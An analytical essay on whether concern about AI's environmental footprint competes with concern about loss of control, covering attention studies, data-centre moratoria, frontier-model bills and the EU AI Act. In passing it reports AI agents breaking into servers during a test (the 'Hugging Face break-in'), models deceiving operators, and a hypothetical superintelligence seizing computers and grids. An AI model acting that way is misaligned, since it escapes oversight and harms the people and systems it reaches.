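Hoes's conclusion is more cautious than the article's title. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones. The argument from finite attention is strongest for institutions, which these experiments didn't study. Someone who has just read five headlines can worry about both kinds of risk, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation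 has limited money for grants.

Arvind Narayanan, the critic of extinction estimates, also separates these two levels. When the article came out, he said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He doesn't think distraction has happened among the groups that lobby governments either, because people working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts despite being reluctant to cooperate.

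### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

At the end of 2023, an AI governance analyst looked for signs of crowding out in what people and institutions had done since that spring's extinction warnings. The analyst disclosed leaning towards the side that worries about extinction.

Part of the work used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. The analyst assumed that interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias depends on interest in extinction risk, interest in AI generally and other influences. In its simplest form, that is

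$$Y_t = \beta X_t + \gamma A_t + u_t,$$

where $Y_t$ is interest in the topic at time $t$, $X_t$ is interest in extinction risk, $A_t$ is interest in AI and $u_t$ is everything else. Crowding out would make $\beta$ negative.

The analyst ran this analysis on 14 topics, including critics such as Whittaker and Buolamwini and the organisations they work with. For ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in extinction risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender (0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest) and the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3), and with fewer searches for copyright (−0.3) and, slightly, AI ethics (−0.1). An effect of 0.3 would move a topic from an average week to one busier than 62% of weeks, so even the largest effects were moderate.

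These estimates measure cause and effect only if the "everything else" that drives searches for a topic is unrelated to whatever drives searches for extinction, which is unlikely, as the analyst admits. Suppose a televised hearing on AI led people to look up both extinction and algorithmic bias. Unless general interest in AI fully accounted for the increase, some of the rise in searches for bias would appear in the results as an effect of interest in extinction, which could hide real displacement. Also, none of the 14 topics was environmental.

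Critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan all had sudden jumps. This is what one would expect if total attention had grown, since an argument attracts attention to both sides. But a critic's follower count doesn't measure concern about the harms the critic discusses, and many of the new followers may have come only to watch the argument.

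The grants are more useful because money is much closer to a fixed pool. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings. That is almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

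This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings quickly deprived such organisations of money. It doesn't rule out a slower effect, since foundations often take months to decide on a grant, and it doesn't show how much the organisations would have received without the warnings. It is also limited evidence about the environment, because the recipients were critics of AI rather than environmental groups, and donors who fund climate work mostly have no reason to take the money from the same budget.

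The analyst found that government action in 2023 was mixed. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and jobs, while three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to extinction.

The analyst also looked at environmentalism for a precedent. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, doesn't think that climate change, the larger and more distant danger, has drawn attention away from air pollution. Climate change gets far more international attention, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But Harish argues that rich countries turned to climate change after bringing their air pollution under control, and that poor countries never stopped caring about dirty air. Air pollution's share of all deaths has fallen over three decades, though it might have fallen faster if climate change had never become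 an issue.

### What the news covered

Newspapers have limited space and reporters, so coverage of one risk could displace coverage of the other even if worrying about one doesn't make readers worry less about the other. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o read articles from 27 countries, pick out the 16,312 that described a negative effect of AI and sort those effects into categories.

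About half of the articles covered social risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and a third covered legal ones such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which in this study include loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.24% of them, and environmental risks in 1.86%, or about 300 articles. Right-leaning outlets had the widest gap, with 9.1% for existential risks and 0.7% for environmental ones, but left-leaning outlets also covered existential risks more often than environmental ones (6.8% versus 2.4%).

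Editors therefore gave existential risk nearly four times as much coverage as environmental harm. It would be easy to read that as displacement, but existential risk took up too little of the news to have displaced much. Suppose that editors had dropped every article about it and filled the gap with the same mix of stories as before. Ignoring articles that covered both, the environmental share would have been

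$$\frac{1.86\%}{1 - 0.0724} \approx 2.0\%.$$

Stories about jobs, elections and privacy took up far more space. A proper test would check whether environmental stories became rarer in the months when extinction stories became more common, which an average over almost three years can't show.

The percentages are also approximate. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. In a check against 1,060 effects labelled by hand, GPT-4o had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. The sample ends in October 2024, just as the largest AI data centres were beginning a tenfold expansion and well before the Hugging Face break-in, so the balance today could be quite different. By 2025, four in ten Americans were very worried about AI's environmental impact, which suggests that the lack of coverage in earlier years hadn't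 stopped people from worrying about it.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI make people want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times on average.

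Jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The test didn't include environmental harm as a theme, so it can't show whether a message about a drained reservoir or a higher electricity bill would have done better than one about extinction.

The method also limits what the ranking means. Respondents had to choose a least compelling message even if they found all four persuasive, so a theme could rank last and still be persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could affect the theme's rank. An odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been average.

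Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which suggest that the critics of 2023 overestimated how much public attention the extinction warnings would hold. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but were never common. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Search volumes rise and fall with the news and are a poor guide to lasting concern, as the researchers acknowledge. The data also don't measure what ministers and their advisers were paying attention to.

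Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger rules against catastrophic risks and conclude that campaigners should start with harms people already care about. Public anger over chatbots' effects on children could lead to independent audits and safety tests, which might later help against larger dangers. They cite the environmental movement as a precedent, since it combined air quality, wildlife and energy security into a single cause. They don't claim that broader protections will follow automatically, since politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

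In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, identified a group it calls "World Guardians". These people worry more than average about climate change and expect AI to make it worse. More than half of them also worry about AI making decisions in war. If people had a fixed amount of worry, those who worried more about one of these things would worry less about the other. However, the foundation singled this group out partly because its members were unusually concerned about AI, so they may not be typical.

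## What each framing has done to law and policy

Worry about AI affected American politics in 2026. In one exit poll from November's midterm elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Legislators have responded to both environmental harm and loss of control, but mostly with separate laws.

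People who fear environmental damage try to regulate data centres through zoning, permits for water, air pollution and grid connections, compulsory disclosure of energy use, and moratoria on building or approving them. People who fear loss of control propose regulating AI models and the companies that develop them, through safety tests before release, independent audits, compulsory incident reports, limits on development, and powers to shut systems down.

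Restrictions on data centres have spread faster than rules for models, partly because they can be imposed with existing powers. Town councils already decide what people may build and state agencies issue water permits, so either can act within weeks. But no town council and few national governments can test whether a model would deceive its operators. The number of laws of each kind is therefore poor evidence of which threat is larger.

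### Pauses on building

By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had enacted data center moratoria and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

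On 14 July, New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for large data centres while officials write common standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The law firm Linklaters notes that by May, data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid. New York's legislature has passed a stricter moratorium, which Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Supporters rallied for it on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

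The most surprising pause is in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has 245 data centres in operation or under construction. The county expects them to bring in $1.3 billion in 2027, or 40% of its revenue, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*, a Russian account of a trade press report. In Edmond, Oklahoma, which also has a pause, a council member said no developer had approached the city, according to KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026). A count of moratoria therefore combines those that stop large projects with others that have not yet stopped any.

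| Place | What officials have paused | Size covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | State environmental permits | 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year from July 2026 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | New applications for data centres and substations | Any | 12 months from September 2026 |
| Oklahoma City | Rezoning and building permits | Over 75 megawatts | To the end of 2027 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building permits | Any | To the end of June 2027 |
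| Denton, Texas | Approval of new data centres | Any | 90 days |

More states may adopt moratoriums on data centers. Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, in effect a moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and that legislators there are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months. One of the first legislators to propose it worries that later supporters will use the moratorium to weaken the rules that follow.

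Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to the grid. Such a pause may not stop a company that can generate its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis, and a site without a grid connection may pollute more.

Most local moratoria are pauses that give councils time to write rules, as Aton notes, and councils have little choice under the law. A permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because a data centre is a lawful use of land, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Even a temporary halt can be challenged if state law gave the council no power to impose it, or if the council skipped public notice or used only a resolution to suspend an ordinance. Courts have decided few such cases.

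Officials rarely cite loss of control as a reason for pausing data center construction. Denton's council cited utility costs, environmental impacts and grid reliability, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Once a city has set its noise limits and water rules, any company that meets them can build a data center, regardless of what it plans to run there.

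### Electricity bills and the December law

Much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills, and Congress has done more about this complaint than about either environmental harm or loss of control. Higher bills are not an environmental harm. A data centre that runs on new wind farms could still raise its neighbours' bills if they have to pay for the power lines.

The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would have required state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Democrats blocked it in the Senate on 30 September because regulators could have considered the idea and then done nothing, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The vote was 57 to 43 in favour, three short of the 60 needed. About six in ten Americans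 support limiting the number of new data centres, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026), but neither side had proposed a limit in that debate.

On 3 December, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply. The law also shortens environmental reviews, limits who can sue to stop a project and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. It makes gas pipelines between states easier to build and also benefits high-voltage lines that carry renewable power. Environmental groups opposed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*.

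The law therefore addresses the complaint about bills in a way that could worsen the environmental damage. It may also make loss of control slightly more likely, because companies that can build faster can train and run more capable systems sooner, and the data-centre provisions set no safety conditions for those systems.

### Rules for frontier models

American policy on the most capable AI models still relies heavily on promises. In September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of the commitments AP describes concerns energy, water or emissions. Trump had handled electricity separately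 in March, when he invited technology companies to the White House to commit to generating their own power, according to PBS.

The accord now has a deadline. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The deadline makes it easier to see which developers have kept their promise, but a company that hires its own auditor has some freedom to pick a lenient one.

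Several bills would turn companies' promises into legal duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a large gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which made the bill famous, began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill apparently would not have covered it.

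Hashim and colleagues describe three broader proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before each release. The first version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on developers, but the revised version and the other two proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

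States have also moved first on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. Illinois's SB 315 addresses frontier safety rather than the siting of data centres. A developer could meet every requirement of such laws while running its models on electricity from a coal plant.

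Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects of the federal bills. But Trump objects to anything that might hinder the industry, and he can veto the bills.

### The two duties in Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties related to both environmental harm and loss of control. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it or use less energy. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless the model is among the most powerful.

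The duty that addresses loss of control is stricter but covers fewer models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train, must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the code promise to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level.

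Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding, and a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking either duty. A company can meet the energy duty by recording its energy use, however high, but to meet the other duty it has to show that it has looked for danger and reduced it.

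The Act does count serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, but only if an incident or malfunction causes it. The environmental argument is largely about harm from AI that works as intended, which falls outside that definition. Other EU law covers some of this harm. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use to a European database, although again they don't have to cut it.

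### The bill that joins the two threats

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, is the clearest attempt to deal with both threats at once. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

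The bill opens with 16 findings meant to justify a halt to data centre construction, but only one concerns electricity use. The others mostly quote technology leaders on lost jobs, surveillance and the danger to humanity. They include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, and a 2023 open letter's question about whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

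Construction and upgrading would stop, including at sites where work had already begun, until Congress passed laws that:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten "the future of humanity", among other things;
- share the economic gains of AI with workers and prevent AI from displacing them;
- ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if affected communities can reject them.

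One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The sponsors call it a pause, but it could last a very long time because almost any data centre on today's grids adds some carbon emissions and nobody knows how to prevent AI from displacing any workers.

The bill counts a site of any size as an AI data centre if people use it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, so a large weather-forecasting supercomputer could qualify even if it ran no AI models.

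The export clause would ban sales of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No country has such laws, so the ban would at first apply almost everywhere.

The two sponsors' offices describe the bill a little differently. Sanders's list of what unsafe AI might threaten ends with the future of humanity. In Ocasio-Cortez's June announcement, the same list ends with "long-term economic and social stability", though she also speaks of the "existential harm" AI poses to society. Supporters of the bill don't have to give its two causes equal weight.

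WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported when the bill was new that it was unlikely to advance in either house. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and neither house has passed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In September, Sanders also unveiled a more direct measure, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Someone who fears only loss of control would presumably prefer that bill, because it targets the dangerous system without restricting ordinary data centres.

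### Calls to slow AI down

By late 2026, some of the people building the most capable systems were also calling for slower development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they proceed, and governments to cooperate internationally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

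Unlike a moratorium, these calls concern the development of frontier models and leave companies free to build data centres. They also tend to depend on what others do. The Senate bill cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of a slowdown, but both said earlier in 2026 that they would support one if other countries slowed down too. Sanders's bill would stop American construction regardless of what other countries do.

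A company might favour a slowdown that binds everyone because it wants to hold back its rivals, or because it sincerely wants to slow down but fears that stopping alone might hand the lead to a less careful competitor. The Associated Press notes that nobody knows how much oversight the companies would accept. Admitting the outside evaluators is a better test of sincerity, since each company can do so without waiting for the others.

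### Whether the two movements have joined forces

Opponents of data centres and advocates of AI safety have to some extent supported each other's causes. William Lawrence of Michigan, a new member of Congress, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. The Existential Risk Observatory had already signed the Green Screen Coalition's statement on AI's environmental limits.

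Voters link the two subjects as well. In CBS News' exit poll, most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and they opposed having a data centre in their community. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. The poll doesn't show whether people opposed data centres because they distrusted AI, or came to distrust AI because they objected to a noisy building. It also doesn't show how many of those who expected harm had loss of control in mind, rather than other harms such as job losses or the spread of lies.

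The alliance is much weaker in the laws. Local moratoria don't depend on safety tests, and the main frontier bills focus on what models can do. The two movements also have different opponents. An environmental campaigner in New Mexico is fighting Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data-centre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI, while a safety advocate may welcome Sam Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI.

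There was little sign in 2026 that concern about one threat crowded out laws on the other. Moratoria and frontier safety bills both multiplied that year, in some cases with the same politicians behind them. Both may have grown because people were paying more attention to AI in general, so their simultaneous growth is weak evidence that either movement helped the other.

### Halting construction as a remedy for both

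The argument for a joint remedy is that companies need data centres to train and run advanced AI, so building fewer would reduce pollution and slow progress towards systems that people might not be able to control. A construction halt is also easier to enforce than a limit on training, because inspectors can see a building and its power lines but can't easily tell from outside whether a training run is dangerous.

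One weakness of a halt to construction is that it would limit the growth of AI's electricity use more reliably than the growth of its abilities. Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and because the energy needed for each AI task keeps falling steeply, they could do far more each year with the same supply of electricity. Some of that gain comes from new chips, which the Senate bill's ban on upgrades might block, but companies could still use better software.

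Another objection is that building would move elsewhere. This is most obvious for a single town, whose moratorium may only send a developer to the next county. A national halt could send developers abroad. Suppose that a halt prevents data centres from using an amount of electricity $D$ at home, and that a share $L$ of this use reappears abroad. If a kilowatt-hour causes emissions of $c_h$ at home and $c_a$ abroad, the emissions avoided are

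$$D\,(c_h - L\,c_a).$$

A halt on building data centres reduces emissions only if the share of construction that moves abroad is smaller than the carbon intensity of electricity at home divided by that abroad. If electricity emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour at home and 0.6 kg abroad, the halt would make climate change worse once more than two-thirds of the construction moved. Water and air pollution would also move with the data centres, affecting people near the new sites instead of those near the old ones.

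The halt still reduces the world's total computing power if some of the construction doesn't move abroad. But the risk of losing control also depends on who gets the computing power that does move. If it goes to developers who test their models less, the risk could rise even as the total falls, and a system that escaped control abroad wouldn't stay there.

The export clause in Sanders's bill addresses this objection. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so an export ban would keep much of the construction from moving abroad, at least until other countries made enough good chips. Smuggling could also undermine the ban. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that a Singapore-based data centre company helped supply them there anyway. A ban covering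 nearly every country would be much harder to enforce.

Clean power could weaken the alliance. A company could run a data centre on solar panels and batteries, recycle its cooling water, pay for its own power lines and win its neighbours' consent. That would remove most of the environmental objections, leaving mainly those about minerals, land and waste, but it would not make the AI inside any easier to control. Under Sanders's bill, construction would still have to wait for a system of safety approvals, whereas under a typical local moratorium it could start as soon as the new rules were ready. Many environmental campaigners would count that as a success.

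## Objections to ranking the two risks

Some campaigners favour a halt to data-centre construction because it spares them from choosing between pollution and loss of control. Others think nobody should rank the two threats. They argue that the threats share a cause, that they worsen each other, that the evidence for them differs in kind, or that different people can work on each. All four arguments have some truth, but money, staff and legislative time are limited, so people who decline to rank the threats still end up dividing those resources between them.

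### One race behind both threats

Companies are competing to build larger AI systems, which need more data centres and so add to AI's environmental footprint. The competition also leads companies to spend less time on safety tests. Slowing this competition might therefore reduce both threats. Baum (2016) made an early version of this argument about short-term and long-term worries in general, writing that people with either kind of worry "face an uphill battle" as long as researchers build AI for its own sake.

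Brauner and Chan trace many of AI's harms to two root causes: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and companies and public bodies face competitive or financial pressure with little accountability. They mention the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. They don't discuss data centres, but the turbines that xAI ran without an air permit in Memphis fit the second cause. The first cause doesn't apply to data centres' pollution, which occurs even when the AI inside them behaves as intended.

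Some remedies seem to address both threats. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor who is using large amounts of computing power and why, and the same inspectors could record electricity and water use. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) proposes taxing AI computation so that the public shares in the profits and companies pay for more of the environmental damage. A company could avoid a carbon tax by switching to solar power, but it would still owe a tax on computation, which would also make large training runs more expensive. But the richest developers, who train the most capable systems, could best afford to pay the tax.

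The main reply is that one remedy may not address both risks, even if they share a cause. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but thinks most environmental complaints about data centres are mistaken, points out that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites. As far as he knows, no local ban has blocked one of them. Bans mostly affect data centres that run finished models for customers. He also relays Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere.

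Limits on everyday AI use and limits on training would mostly address different threats. Aczel and colleagues estimate that everyday use accounts for 80 to 90% of AI's electricity, so limits on ordinary data centres could cut much of the environmental footprint while the most worrying training continued. A strict licence for frontier training would restrict that training but leave much of the footprint in place. However, limits on everyday use might also slow gradual disempowerment, a form of loss of control that depends on how widely people use AI.

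A remedy for one risk can also make the other harder to address. Masley observes that governments can more easily find frontier training while it happens at a few enormous sites. New York's pause covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more, which gives developers a reason to build smaller ones. If they spread training across many small sites, regulators would find it harder to monitor.

Masley accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, so he doesn't oppose every joint remedy. Omaar criticizes the Senate bill that attempts one, arguing in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up* that its sponsors chose the moratorium first and then collected fears to justify it. A policy can be good even if its supporters back it for different reasons, but when they have to compromise, they need a ranking to know which purpose they would give up last.

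### Risks that feed one another

Ranking two dangers usually means estimating each one separately, which can mislead if one makes the other worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or irreversible decline. An *accumulative* risk builds through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

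In the decisive pathway, a single superintelligent system gains control of some computers, which helps it gain control of more. It spreads through markets, factories and power grids because they all depend on computers. Each gain also makes it harder for people to intervene, so nothing slows the process down.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040, in which no single AI system is dangerous enough to end civilisation. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of people's trust in what they see. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices have given criminals millions of ways into computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments riot instead of cooperating. Countries preoccupied with their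 own emergencies can't organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

This differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no trigger or collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her only in part, because vaccines also spread quickly through that connected world and most economies recovered. Her scenario shows how a collapse might happen but not how likely it is, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

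Environmental damage seems a natural example of accumulation, and Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative pathway to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor. She lists AI's energy use among its social risks but leaves it out of the 2040 story. Grey and Segerie adopt the same two categories, and their accumulative risks include mass unemployment and the concentration of power, but not environmental damage. One could add it to Kasirzadeh's story, for example by supposing that data centres and heatwaves had strained the grids before the attack. That step is plausible, but nobody has estimated how much it would add to the risk.

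Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a related argument about existing AI. An existential risk factor increases the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, or makes people less able to respond to one, but wouldn't end those prospects by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to build or use worse weapons.

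One of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pathways runs from AI to climate change. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and false or divisive posts often do. People then disagree more about basic facts, and politicians who fear their own supporters refuse to compromise. Governments fail to pass climate laws, so emissions stay higher for longer and a climate catastrophe becomes more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also count the emissions from training models, but their figure of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a single model is badly out of date. Aczel and colleagues' estimate of the electricity used to train GPT-4 implies roughly 70 to 100 times as much.

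An AI arms race between countries can also worsen both threats without either one causing the other. Governments that fear falling behind spend heavily on AI and tolerate weaker safety precautions, which makes losing control of a very capable system more likely. The race also diverts money and attention from other dangers, including climate change.

Interactions like these are a good reason to estimate the threats together, but they don't make ranking impossible. If cutting pollution also made losing control less likely, a government could count that benefit as part of the policy's value. Strong interactions might also show that people are ranking the wrong things. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively suggest that relations between countries deserve particular attention, because they affect five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram. Schneier on Security calls the concentration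 of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society. Both judgements are still rankings, because they put a cause of several harms ahead of any one harm.

### Evidence of different kinds

A third objection is that a single scale hides differences in the evidence for each risk. Researchers can measure much of AI's environmental footprint, but they have to infer the chance of a permanent loss of control. The Delphi panel's figures of 12% for environmental harm and 9% for misalignment look comparable, but they don't show which would change more with better evidence.

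Toby Ord drew a similar contrast between nuclear war and climate change in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes. Nuclear weapons pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, whereas with climate change some level of catastrophe is assured and the main uncertainty is "just how bad it will be". Loss of control resembles nuclear war in this respect, although there is even less experience to draw on.

For both environmental harm and loss of control, researchers can observe the mild harms but have to infer the severe ones, so the two threats don't divide neatly into one measured and one inferred. Investigators have counted the servers that OpenAI's agents broke into, while nobody has measured systemic environmental risk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that harms which build up through everyday use are hard to assess because no single event clearly breaks a rule.

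The usual remedy is to give a range for each estimate and check whether the ranking holds across those ranges. If it doesn't, the ranking is unknown. Even then, someone has to decide what to fund this year, and they can't infer how much to spend on one threat from the lack of good data about it.

### Separate people for separate problems

Societies usually work on many problems at once rather than in order of priority, and a hydrologist who studies how data centres affect rivers can't easily switch to studying deception in language models. The Future of Life Institute (2018) made this argument about immediate and longer-term AI safety. It described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much" rather than one fixed pie. It added that the two fields attract different people, since those who care most about social justice are more likely to work on biased algorithms and those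 who care most about the distant future are more likely to work on superintelligence.

This argument is convincing for individuals, who should usually consider what they are good at before asking which problem is largest. It is weaker for funding, because even if both budgets are growing, somebody still decides how quickly each one grows. The institute also made the argument when long-term AI safety was a very small field that had drawn few researchers away from other work, and it campaigns on one of the two problems.

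A division of labour also doesn't help foundations and legislatures, which can support work on both threats but have to decide how much of their resources each should get.

### Why declining to rank is still a choice

Suppose a minister with ten officials to assign refuses to say which threat is more pressing. If eight of them work on data centres and two on frontier models, the minister has set a priority without giving a reason for it, so colleagues can't challenge the assumption behind it. The split may reflect which department asked first, which companies lobbied hardest, or which danger is easier to picture. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that a specific catastrophic event is easier to imagine and describe than harm that builds up slowly, so the slow harm may receive less attention.

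An organisation can say that it takes all kinds of risk seriously and still rank them. In its position paper, AlgorithmWatch says that it takes short-term and long-term risks seriously, but the paper's title is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI, not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

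Masley worries that action on environmental harm could crowd out action on loss of control in politics too. A politician who supports a data-centre moratorium may satisfy voters who want something done about AI, and a later bill on frontier models may then look unnecessary. The experiments on crowding out found little sign of it among ordinary readers, but they didn't study legislatures.

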